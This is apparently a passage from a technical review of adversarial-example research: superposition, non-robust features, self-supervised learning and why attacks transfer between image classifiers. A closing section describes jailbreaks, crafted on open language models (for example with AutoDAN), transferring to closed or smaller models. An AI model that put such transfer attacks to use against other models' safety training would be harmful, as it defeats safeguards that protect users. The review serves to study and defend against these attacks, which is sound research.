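| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

With a two-dimensional bottleneck, interference between the classes largely determines how an attack affects the other classes. With ten dimensions, one for each class, interference explains little of this effect. But robust accuracy barely changes. Of the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies about 20% correctly under attack with two dimensions and about 15% with ten. In the toy task, by contrast, removing the bottleneck eliminated adversarial examples.

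Stevinson and colleagues cite the steady robust accuracy as evidence that low capacity doesn't cause the vulnerability. This result also implies that overlap between classes in the last layer isn't the main cause. Earlier layers could still contain harmful superposition, but nobody has the list of their features needed to measure it. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

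They found a similar pattern without a deliberate bottleneck. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The class directions were also arranged similarly across training runs, as the transfer argument requires, but they tested transfer only in the toy task. When they fine-tuned a transformer already trained on millions of other images, the classes ended up evenly spaced and in a different order in each run. The shared arrangement therefore seems to depend on which classes are hard for a network to tell apart.

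To study earlier layers, researchers have to estimate the features. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's output from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each input. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the layer outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, since they know of no other reason for the error to fall.

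In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active dictionary directions per image from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference would have this effect, because an attacker who exploits overlaps between features has to activate many of them slightly. But an attack that added many real non-robust features would also activate more directions, so the increase is consistent with both explanations.

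Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the effective number of features from how activity is shared among the dictionary directions. If direction i has a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

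Four equally active directions count as four features. If one has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models, where the true amount is known, the measured and true amounts had a correlation of 0.94.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in some networks and reduced it in others. Networks with two classes used up to twice as many, while networks with ten classes lost up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, whereas a network without it has to drop some.

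This contradicts the general claim that robust networks have less superposition, but it may not contradict what Gorton and Lewis measured. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-18 may have too little capacity to add features there. The two groups also used different measures, both of which depend on the quality of the autoencoders. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their counts only for comparisons because different training settings can give different numbers for the same network.

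### Bug, feature or both

Interpretability researchers disagreed about what the first toy results meant. Some concluded that adversarial examples are definitely features, arguing that a network with more features might be easier to attack because an attacker has more features to alter, whether or not those features overlap. They also noted that Nakkiran needed a special objective to make adversarial examples that were bugs, which suggests that ordinary attacks don't exploit bugs. Others objected that superposition explains how adversarial examples can be so common, even in large models, and still be bugs.

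Later experiments weaken both arguments for the feature side. Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. If only the number of features mattered, attacks should have used that class too. Crawford and colleagues found that, at the smallest perturbation budget they tested, most successful PGD attacks on a standard network are bugs, even without a special objective.

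Another argument against superposition as an explanation for adversarial vulnerability was that deep, narrow networks can be more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though narrow layers should have to pack their features more tightly. Defenders of the explanation replied that superposition depends on the number of features per neuron, so two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons might have similar amounts of it. Neither side had measured superposition in those networks, so the argument is inconclusive.

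Interference is a bug by the definition used so far. In the example, frog evidence raises the cat score even though it doesn't predict "cat". The frog feature is useful for recognising frogs, but it affects the cat score only because of how the network stores it. The cat score is therefore much like Goh's mixtures of a useful signal and a fragile, irrelevant one.

Unlike those mixtures, though, the overlap in the example can't be removed unless the network gains another dimension or gives up one of its three features. A bug of this kind can persist because it comes with extra accuracy. This undercuts the remark by Engstrom and colleagues that a world of bugs would be good news, at least for a network of fixed size. Superposition is also a possible explanation, besides the loss of non-robust features, for why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

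However, interference doesn't explain the relabelling experiment well. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learn from the relabelled images because attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". But those circuits are useful for their own classes, so a new network trained on the attacked dog in the example, labelled "cat", would learn to associate both dog and frog evidence with "cat". It would then misclassify ordinary dogs and frogs. Only the small increase in cat evidence would help it recognise real cats. With fixed targets, an interference-based attack should therefore lead the new network to learn the shifted labels, as Nakkiran's perturbations did. In the original experiment, the new network learned more about the correct labels than the shifted ones from the PGD perturbations, so they can't consist of interference alone. Gorton and Lewis ran no relabelling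 experiment to test their explanation.

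## Whether the features help other kinds of learning

Every network in the relabelling experiments learned from labelled images. If non-robust features are real patterns in photographs, networks that learn without labels might be expected to pick them up too. Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves:

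- Contrastive learning makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains a network to represent the two copies alike and to keep them apart from copies of other images.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of each image and trains a network to fill them in from the rest.
- Diffusion models learn to estimate the random noise that someone has added to an image, so that they can remove it.

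### Scoring a feature across methods

Li and colleagues made a robust and a non-robust version of the training images in CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Both versions follow the procedure for the robustified dataset, but the non-robust one uses a standard network as the filter and limits each alteration to an L2 size of 0.5. In the non-robust version, a ship altered to match a dog is labeled "dog" but still looks like a ship because the alteration is small.

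They then scored each version in four steps:

1. Train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, on one version of the images.
2. Freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier, called a probe, to its outputs. The probe uses the labels of the same images.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on the test set.
4. Divide by the accuracy that the same method reaches after training on natural images.

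For a feature g, dataset D and learning method T, the result is the relative usefulness

$$RU(g, D, T) = \frac{U(g, D, T)}{U(D, T)}$$

where U is the probe's accuracy. The division stops a method that does badly on all images from dragging every score down. A feature's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness across the methods.

| Training images | Masked modelling | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
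|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

On CIFAR-10, the overall score is 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the paper prints overall scores of 0.672 and 0.134, but the lowest entries are 0.691 and 0.074. The non-robust images are nearly as good as natural ones for supervised learning on CIFAR-10 and much worse for the other methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method rather than real features.

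The paper calls non-robust features "largely useless" under self-supervised learning, which overstates its CIFAR-10 result. Its contrastive encoder reaches about 78.5% accuracy after training on natural images, and the table reports scores as fractions of that accuracy. Guessing would score about 0.13, while non-robust features score 0.433, which is roughly 34% accuracy and more than three times chance.

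### What the probe measures

The probe learns from the non-robust images, where the visible content has no connection with the label. An encoder that captured every visible shape but ignored the faint patterns could separate real dogs from real ships very well, but its probe would be trained on ships labelled "dog", "frog" and "truck" equally often and would learn nothing. The score therefore measures how much of the faint pattern survives in the encoder's output, not whether the pattern predicts the class in natural photographs.

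Self-supervised training does little to make an encoder keep such patterns. A change of L2 size 0.5 adds an average squared difference of about 0.00008 per pixel value, while the natural variance of CIFAR-10 pixel values is about 0.06. Ignoring the pattern would therefore raise a masked-modelling network's error by only about a thousandth of that variance. Supervised training does favor keeping the faint pattern, because nothing else in these images predicts the label. A method that trains without labels can therefore leave a pattern unused even when it predicts them.

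The encoders also differed in architecture as well as training method. The masked-modelling encoder was a small vision transformer, and the contrastive one was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The transformer scored lowest on CIFAR-10, which might partly reflect its architecture, but the ResNet-18 scored lowest on Tiny-ImageNet, so architecture can't explain the whole pattern.

The results also don't contradict the 2019 definitions, which don't mention a training method. The supervised score of 0.914 agrees with them. Li and colleagues replace these definitions with a stricter standard, under which a feature is truly useful only if it yields good representations across training methods. They motivate this standard with backdoors, which are marks that someone adds to the training images of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class. But a backdoor mark helps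 only on images that contain it, whereas the features in the relabelling experiments helped on unaltered test photographs.

Their result does count against a broader reading of the hypothesis, in which non-robust features depend only on the data and any capable learner would find them. The result fits the view of Crawford and colleagues that features depend on how a model processes its input.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features act as shortcuts that mislead standard models on unperturbed images. It identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and presents causal evidence about the mechanism. Such a set exists for almost any two imperfect classifiers, so the paper's claim depends on the causal evidence. Even if that evidence holds up, a feature can mislead models on some images and still be useful in the 2019 sense,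 which requires only a positive correlation with the label on average.

### Features taken from self-supervised networks

Another objection is that the non-robust patterns came from a supervised network, which favours supervised learning from the start. Li and colleagues addressed this by also extracting patterns from each of the self-supervised networks. For the contrastive network, they altered a starting image until its representation matched that of a target photograph. For the other two, they altered it until the target could be recovered from the network's output. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, for images built up from random noise.

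| Source of the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked modelling | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked modelling | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method learns best from its own patterns, so the original result didn't depend only on using a supervised source. The 60.0% result also shows that learning without labels can pick up faint patterns when they suit the method. Starting from noise helps because the image has no visible ship to compete with the pattern. When the images started as other photographs, contrastive learning still reached 41.8% on contrastive patterns, and supervised learning reached 22.2%.

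The separation between methods isn't complete, however. Contrastive learning does almost as well on the masked-modelling patterns as masked modelling does, and supervised learning gets about twice chance accuracy from the contrastive patterns. If the shortcuts were strictly specific to one method, every other method would perform at chance on them.

### Attacks that cross between methods

If the methods rely on different fragile patterns, an attack on one should have little effect on another. Li and colleagues found that raising an image's contrastive loss barely affected its classification loss, and vice versa. Adversarial examples also transferred well among three supervised architectures, but poorly between models that shared an architecture and were trained with different learning methods.

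Part of the gap comes from the design of the attack. In one test, accuracy was 78.5% without an attack and 70.3% under an attack on the full contrastive loss, which involves random augmentation and an extra output layer. Without those two parts, the attack lowered accuracy to 59.8%. An attack that pushed the image's representation as far as possible from the original lowered it to 33.2%, compared with 0.8% for an attack on the classification loss. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between methods is not absolute.

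There is also evidence in the other direction. *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness* (2022) credits Mao and colleagues with first noticing, in 2021, that attacks on a classifier also disrupt contrastive learning. Mao's team used this to repair attacked images by adjusting each image to lower its contrastive loss, which doesn't require the correct label. The repair could work only if the attack had disturbed something that the contrastive task depends on.

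### Robustified images without labels

Li and colleagues also found that training on robust features did not make self-supervised encoders robust. They trained the encoders on robustified CIFAR-10 images, added a linear probe, and ran AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 0.2% for contrastive learning, 2.7% for masked modelling and 2.5% for diffusion, compared with 0.2%, 2.3% and 3.4% for encoders trained on natural images. Filtering the images through a contrastively trained robust network didn't help either, as no self-supervised encoder scored above 1.3%.

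Supervised networks did somewhat better, though the figures vary. The figure is 3.65% at an L2 budget of 0.5 in the main results, but about 19% for a similar set-up in the comparison of augmentation settings.

Li and colleagues also write that there is no evidence so far that robust features exist in real datasets, "at least not extractable". That is wrong under the 2019 definitions, because Goh's ten linear features for CIFAR-10 are provably robust at an L2 budget of 0.25. The experiment casts doubt on the narrower claim that images rebuilt from robust features are enough to make a new network robust.

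### How vulnerable self-supervised networks are

If fragile patterns came mainly from supervised learning, a network trained without labels might resist attacks better. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one on ImageNet. Averaged over several attacks, the supervised network lost 55% of its accuracy. Five of the self-supervised networks lost between 46% and 53%, one lost 55%, and one lost 57%. In object detection (locating objects) and image segmentation (labeling every pixel), all eight lost roughly three quarters of their performance or more. In these tests, training without labels made at most a modest difference to robustness.

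*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) found the opposite for contrastive methods, which lost more accuracy under attack than supervised ones on both CIFAR and ImageNet. It attributes this to contrastive training spreading representations evenly, an explanation that doesn't involve predictive patterns. The gap between classes was 1.98 times the spread within a class in supervised models but only 1.19 times in self-supervised models, so a smaller perturbation is enough to cross into another class.

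Çağatan and colleagues dispute the ordering because MoCoV3, the most robust network in their comparison, is contrastive. MoCoV1, the first version, lost 71% of its accuracy under attack, while MoCoV3 lost 46%. Differences within one family of methods are therefore larger than the difference between learning with and without labels. None of these comparisons identifies which features the networks use, as the relabelling test tries to do.

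### Drones and medical images

The relabelling test has also had mixed results on tasks other than classifying everyday photographs. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell drones from everything else. Such one-class tasks are harder in one respect, because "everything else" at test time may include things absent from training, such as jeeps. They froze three small networks already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new classifier on top, using 656 images, half of them drones.

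Lau and colleagues raised the L∞ budget to 0.25 and 0.5 because the budgets used in earlier studies had little effect. A budget of 0.25 lets every pixel value change by about 64 brightness steps, which is easily visible and sixteen times the common budget of 4/255. They then ran the random-target experiment and tested the new classifiers on images attacked and relabelled in the same way as the training images. The classifiers were almost perfect for two of the three networks (MobileNetV3 and ResNet-18) and no better than chance for EfficientNet-B0. Lau and colleagues conclude that one-class classifiers sometimes learn features that are neither useful nor robust, which makes them bugs in the terms of the 2019 debate.

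But success on attacked test images doesn't establish that a feature is useful, because a classifier can succeed by recognising the marks of the attack. The 2019 experiment tested on unmodified images, and all three networks fail by that standard. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, the average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks drones above other images, was between 0.039 and 0.046, against 0.035 for a random ranking. This is evidence of bugs for all three networks, which goes further than the paper's title, but the setting was unusual. The networks learned their features from ImageNet rather than from drone images, the training set was tiny, and a perturbation this large may hide any faint pattern. Scores on unmodified images rose when the researchers used smaller budgets.

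The results were more clearly positive on medical images. Mouton and colleagues ran the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images with an L∞ budget of 4/255, and tested on unmodified images. On tissue slides in nine classes, a network trained on the relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59.2%, compared with 11% by chance. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it reached 81.6%, compared with 50% by chance. Random targets can leak some robust features, and the study did not include the fixed-target version, which rules out this leakage.

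### Convolutional networks and transformers

The five architectures that learned from the fixed-target images in 2019 were all convolutional networks, which first analyse small neighbouring regions of an image and then combine the results. Vision transformers relate distant patches to each other from the first layer, so they might rely on different fragile patterns.

Most of the evidence compares how robust transformers and ResNets are. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that transformers trained on enough data were generally at least as robust as comparable ResNets. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) cites a later comparison in which the two were about equally robust when trained the same way. The effect of architecture also depends on the learning method. Çağatan and colleagues found that switching from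 a ResNet to a transformer made MoCoV3 less robust but made DINO, another self-supervised method, more robust. Equal robustness doesn't show that the two architectures use the same features, because they could rely on different features that are equally fragile.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filters adversarial examples by frequency, where high frequencies carry fine detail and low ones carry broad shading. Attacks on convolutional networks worked mainly through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones. The two kinds of network are thus probably sensitive to partly different patterns. They may share some in the middle range, but patterns in the same range can also be unrelated. A more direct test would be to train a transformer on fixed-target images made with a convolutional network, and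 then do the reverse. Mouton and colleagues, who used only convolutional networks, expect similar results for transformers but list this as still to be verified.

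## Why adversarial examples transfer between models

Adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called adversarial transferability. An attacker can therefore often fool a network without access to its weights, by training a substitute network and making adversarial examples for that. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier findings on transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found it between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on separate sets of images. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues found it between neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees.

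Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples to fragile patterns in the data that separately trained networks will probably all learn. Altering one of these patterns therefore misleads every network that uses it in a similar way. A flaw peculiar to one network can't explain why the same example fools others.

### What shared features predict

Linear classifiers make the explanation exact. Suppose the attacker computes the perturbation on a source classifier with weights w₁ and applies it to a receiving classifier with weights w₂. The strongest L2 attack on the source moves the input by ε directly against w₁, which lowers the receiving classifier's score for the correct class by

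$$\epsilon\,\frac{w_1^\top w_2}{\|w_1\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|w_2\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. A direct attack on the receiving classifier would lower the score by ε‖w₂‖₂, so cos θ is the share of the damage that carries over.

In the two-coordinate example, two classifiers trained separately on plenty of data both learn weights of 1 and 10. The cosine between their weight vectors is 1, and an attack of size 0.5 on either one lowers the accuracy of both from 92% to 2%. A classifier that uses only coordinate 1, the robust one, has a cosine of 0.10 with them, and the same attack lowers its accuracy only from 84% to 83%. Bugs also reduce transfer. If the source classifier puts a weight of 5 on a useless third coordinate, part of the attack's perturbation goes to that coordinate, and the source's cosine with a classifier that lacks the bug falls to 0.90.

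Several predictions follow for real networks. The receiving network should usually make the same mistake as the source, because the added pattern belongs to a particular class. Transfer should be more common between networks that use the same patterns, and forcing two networks to use different patterns should reduce it. Perturbations that avoid the shared patterns shouldn't transfer, as Nakkiran found. An architecture that readily learns the source's patterns from relabelled images should be easy to fool with the source's adversarial examples.

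### The test with five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues tested the last of these predictions with the five architectures they had trained on the fixed-target images: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They used each network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which ranged from about 25% to 50%, to measure how much it had learned from the perturbations. They also trained the same five architectures normally and measured how often adversarial examples from the source ResNet-50 fooled the resulting networks.

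The transfer rates ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, and architectures that learned more from the perturbations were fooled more often. Nakkiran suggested counting a transfer only if the receiving network predicts the attacker's chosen class, because a perturbation might fool a network simply by damaging the image, and then the wrong answers would not favour that class. The rates under this stricter criterion were lower, between 0 and 80%, but the relationship held.

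Five points can show that a relationship probably exists, but not how strong it is. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing perfectly. But if the measured correlation were 0.95, for example, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.42 to above 0.99. One of the five architectures is also the same as the source, which gives it an advantage on both measures. Without it, unrelated rankings of the other four would have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly.

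The correlation also has other possible causes. An architecture that is unusually sensitive to fine detail might learn more from any faint perturbation and be easier to fool with any attack, whether or not it shares patterns with the ResNet-50. Repeating the experiment with a different source model, such as a VGG-16, would separate these explanations. Architectures that resemble a VGG-16 should move up the ranking if shared patterns cause the correlation, but the ranking should stay the same if general sensitivity does.

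Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations to the plot and reported that the new point "fits neatly onto the trendline". This point comes from varying the perturbation, while the other five come from varying the architecture. Removing what other networks respond to also removes what a new network can learn, which is closer to a controlled experiment than a comparison of architectures.

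### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Waseda and colleagues studied which wrong class a network predicts when it is fooled by an adversarial example made for another network. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes, and simpler networks on Fashion-MNIST. They trained three networks of each architecture, two of them from the same starting weights. They then attacked one network on 2,000 test images that every network classified correctly, and sorted the other networks' predictions into three groups: the correct class, the same wrong class as the attacked network, or a different wrong class.

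When an adversarial example fooled both the source and the receiving network, they usually made the same mistake, as expected if they share features. Matching mistakes were more common when the two networks came from the same architecture family, a pattern that held for several sources. This is evidence that general sensitivity doesn't fully explain the five-architecture result.

Two of their correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The share of images that fooled the receiving network correlated above 0.99 with the share that caused the same mistake in both networks, but same mistakes make up most of the fooled images, so the two numbers would rise and fall together almost automatically. The share of same mistakes also had a correlation below −0.90 with a measure of how differently two networks place their decision boundaries. But that measure uses distances along the source network's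 adversarial direction, so it nearly measures transfer itself.

Shared features don't as easily explain why two networks can make different mistakes on the same adversarial example. On STL-10, about 20% of targeted single-step attacks caused different mistakes even when the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations made the networks share a mistake more often but didn't make different mistakes less common. Waseda and colleagues propose that a perturbation can contain non-robust features of several classes at once. If a perturbed cat image has some features of dogs and some of frogs, a network that relies more on the dog features will predict "dog", and one that relies more on the frog features will predict "frog".

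To test this, they perturbed images so that one network would predict one random class and a second network would predict another, which succeeded on over 90% of CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images. They then made two copies of the perturbed images, labelled one with the first network's target class and the other with the second's, and trained new networks on each copy. If the perturbations contained patterns of both classes, networks trained on either copy should learn to recognise ordinary images.

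On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight new networks reached between 50% and 71% accuracy on ordinary test images. The eighth, a ResNet-18 trained on the target labels for a VGG-16, scored 10.2%, which is chance level, although Waseda and colleagues write that every network beat chance. That training run may have failed, since a ResNet-18 in the matching STL-10 test reached 53.7%. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 56% on STL-10 and from 63% to 83% on Fashion-MNIST.

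So one small perturbation can contain learnable patterns of two classes. But the attack was designed to put them there, so this result doesn't show that ordinary attacks cause models to make different mistakes in this way. The targets were also random, so some of the accuracy could come from leaked robust features. Waseda and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute.

They also attacked a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, reasoning that a perturbation has to use patterns both networks share to fool both. The table shows the results of trying 5,000 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks on a VGG-16, as percentages of the attacks that fooled the ResNet-18.

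| | Attack on ResNet-18 alone | Attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 3,012 |
| VGG-16 still correct | 3,910 (85%) | 1,954 (65%) |
| VGG-16 made the same mistake | 426 (9%) | 842 (28%) |
| VGG-16 made a different mistake | 250 (5%) | 216 (7%) |

The joint attack fooled the ResNet-18 less often but roughly tripled the rate of same mistakes. This fits the account well, because patterns that only the ResNet-18 uses don't help fool the DenseNet. Waseda and colleagues also report that different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, but there were fewer successful attacks in total, and different mistakes rose slightly as a share of them. Even the joint attack left the VGG-16 correct on most images, so much of what two networks respond to doesn't affect a third.

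### Slightly robust source networks

Targeted attacks on one standard ImageNet network often fail on others, although they should transfer if the networks share most of their fragile patterns. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, improved transfer by changing the source network. Their sources were a standard ResNet-50 and others adversarially trained with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. For 1,000 images, each from a different class, they ran 300 steps of a targeted attack with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows how often several other networks then assigned the images to the attacker's target class.

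| Receiving network | Standard source | Source trained at L2 0.1 | Source trained at L2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Adversarial examples from the standard source model transfer poorly to the vision transformer and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with written descriptions. Similar architectures don't reliably predict transfer either, since examples from the standard ResNet-50 fooled a DenseNet five times as often as they fooled the second version of the ResNet-50 design. A little adversarial training of the source model raised the success rate on every network in the table. With more adversarial training the rates fell again, which Springer and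 colleagues attribute to very robust networks not relying on the fragile patterns that standard networks use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, an earlier paper by the same team, found the same rise and fall with ordinary PGD.

They next tested how much the networks' internal features overlap. They altered one image until it produced nearly the same activations as an unrelated image in the source's representation layer, the last layer before the final classifier. They then measured how similar the two images' activations were in that layer of the receiving network. Over 9,900 pairs, the cosine similarity in a VGG-16 was 0.33 for the standard source, 0.53 for the source trained at 0.1, and 0.33 for the source trained at 5. The other networks followed a similar curve. The numbers aren't comparable between networks, because some networks may produce fairly similar activations even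 for unrelated images. CLIP, for instance, had a similarity of 0.53 with the standard source, even though that source's adversarial examples almost never fooled it.

Springer and colleagues conclude that the features of standard networks may not overlap much, and that transfer from a standard source may depend on a few highly vulnerable features that the networks share. This conflicts with the claim that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features, but fragile features remain part of the explanation. On a 224 by 224 image, an L∞ budget of 16/255 allows an L2 change of up to 24, about 240 times the budget of 0.1 that gave the best transfer to convolutional networks. A pattern that withstands a change of 0.1 can still be very fragile under an attack of that size. The results therefore suggest that the fragile patterns networks share are mostly the less fragile ones.

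Bugs could also explain part of the improvement. Slight adversarial training may remove quirks of the source model, as in the three-coordinate example, so the attack uses more of its budget on patterns that other models share. Crawford and colleagues found that PGD rarely uses bugs at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which seems to count against this. But their score compares networks of the same architecture, so a pattern that every ResNet-50 but no transformer learns would still count as a data feature. Distinguishing such patterns from ones that most architectures learn would require computing the score across architectures.

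The study used only ResNet-50 source models, which is an important limitation. A VGG or transformer source might share a different set of patterns with the other models.

### Which similarities matter

Earlier, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) compared the decision boundaries of different models in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They estimated that a model's adversarial perturbations span a connected region with about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it. They also found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, including ones unrelated to an attack. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the shared adversarial directions are fragile features that both models use. However, the closeness in other directions shows that the models learn similar functions more generally, so shared boundaries aren't by themselves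 evidence of fragile features.

Tramèr and colleagues also described cases where adversarial examples don't transfer. Waseda and colleagues recount that Tramèr's team added an artificial pattern to MNIST digits and trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can represent different relationships between pixels. Some adversarial examples fooled only one of the two. This is expected if transfer comes from shared features, since a pattern can't mislead a model that can't use it.

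Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain why adversarial examples transfer better in one direction than the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks. Adversarial examples made for a VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but those made for Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG networks. The two VGG networks were the best sources overall, while examples made for several newer networks seemed to transfer mainly within the same family. Part of the difference comes from the measurement, which counted attacks that failed on the source as failed transfers. Resizing the images for networks with different input sizes also lowered the success rate significantly.

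VGG networks may make good sources for transfer attacks partly because they resemble slightly robust networks. In their reply to the *Distill* comments, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far an attack can move a layer's output, relative to how much that output typically differs between two images. By this measure, the first few layers of a VGG-16 were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. No one has shown that this is why VGG attacks transfer, and VGG networks' final predictions are not much more robust than those of a standard ResNet.

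Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, varied the similarity between networks directly. They first trained pairs of small networks on MNIST with an extra penalty that pushed their weights a chosen distance apart. This distance did not correlate with how often attacks transferred. At every distance, the features in a late layer of one network were almost a linear function of the features in the other, so the networks had learned much the same representation despite their different weights.

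They then trained pairs with a penalty on this relationship. For each batch of images, they predicted the second network's features from the first's by linear regression. If R² is the share of the variation that the regression explains, the penalty is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log(1 - R^2)$$

which grows without limit as one set of features becomes perfectly predictable from the other. In the pair they plotted, after reducing each network's features to one dimension, R² fell from 0.991 to 0.605. Attacks transferred considerably less often between the decorrelated networks, though the gap narrowed at larger budgets. Average accuracy on ordinary digits changed little, from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones.

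The researchers intervened on the features, so this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between architectures. But it doesn't identify which features matter, because the penalty acts on all the features in the layer, and any two networks that recognise digits well will represent the ten classes in related ways, whether or not they share fragile patterns. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that the penalty makes the networks learn different non-robust features. As partial support, they combined it with DVERGE, a method by Huanrui Yang and colleagues that trains networks to have different non-robust features. Pairs that started with the penalty had lower transfer rates after DVERGE training than pairs that started without it. A more direct check would be to relabel one network's perturbations and test whether the other learns from them.

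Transfer depends on the training objective as well as the architecture. Attacks transfer poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, so Li and colleagues argued that shared features explain transfer only among models trained with similar objectives. CLIP is a partial exception. It was trained without ImageNet labels, yet attacks made on the source model trained at an L2 budget of 1 caused it to predict the attacker's class on about a quarter of the images. Some fragile patterns therefore transfer between objectives, but attacks on a standard network rarely use them.

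Two networks can fail alike for reasons other than sharing features. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred only when the networks had also packed their features together in the same arrangement. Both accounts predict that networks with similar representations will show more transfer and make more of the same mistakes, so transfer rates alone can't distinguish the two. The five-architecture test adds evidence that the packing account doesn't readily explain, because it measures learning by accuracy on ordinary photographs.

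### Language models

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful answers its developers trained it to refuse, can also transfer between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes attackers developing jailbreaks on openly available models and then using them on closed ones, as well as transfer from small models to large ones. The paper also considers whether defenders could exploit transfer from large models to small ones. In its example, a prompt that the automated system AutoDAN generated to attack a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also drew an unsafe response from OPT-125m, which has 125 million.

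The difference in size makes the example look like stronger evidence of shared vulnerability than it is. OPT-125m is a basic text predictor without the safety training that chat models get, so it may produce unsafe text without any jailbreak. Showing that the attack transferred would require comparing the model's responses to the same request with and without the jailbreak.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes that jailbreaks transfer between language models because the models share representations, an explanation close to the one for images. Its experiments on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models include changing internal activations and distilling one model into another. Both techniques can in principle test cause and effect, as the decorrelation penalty did for digit classifiers. If shared representations cause transfer, making two models' representations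 more alike should make jailbreaks transfer more often between them.

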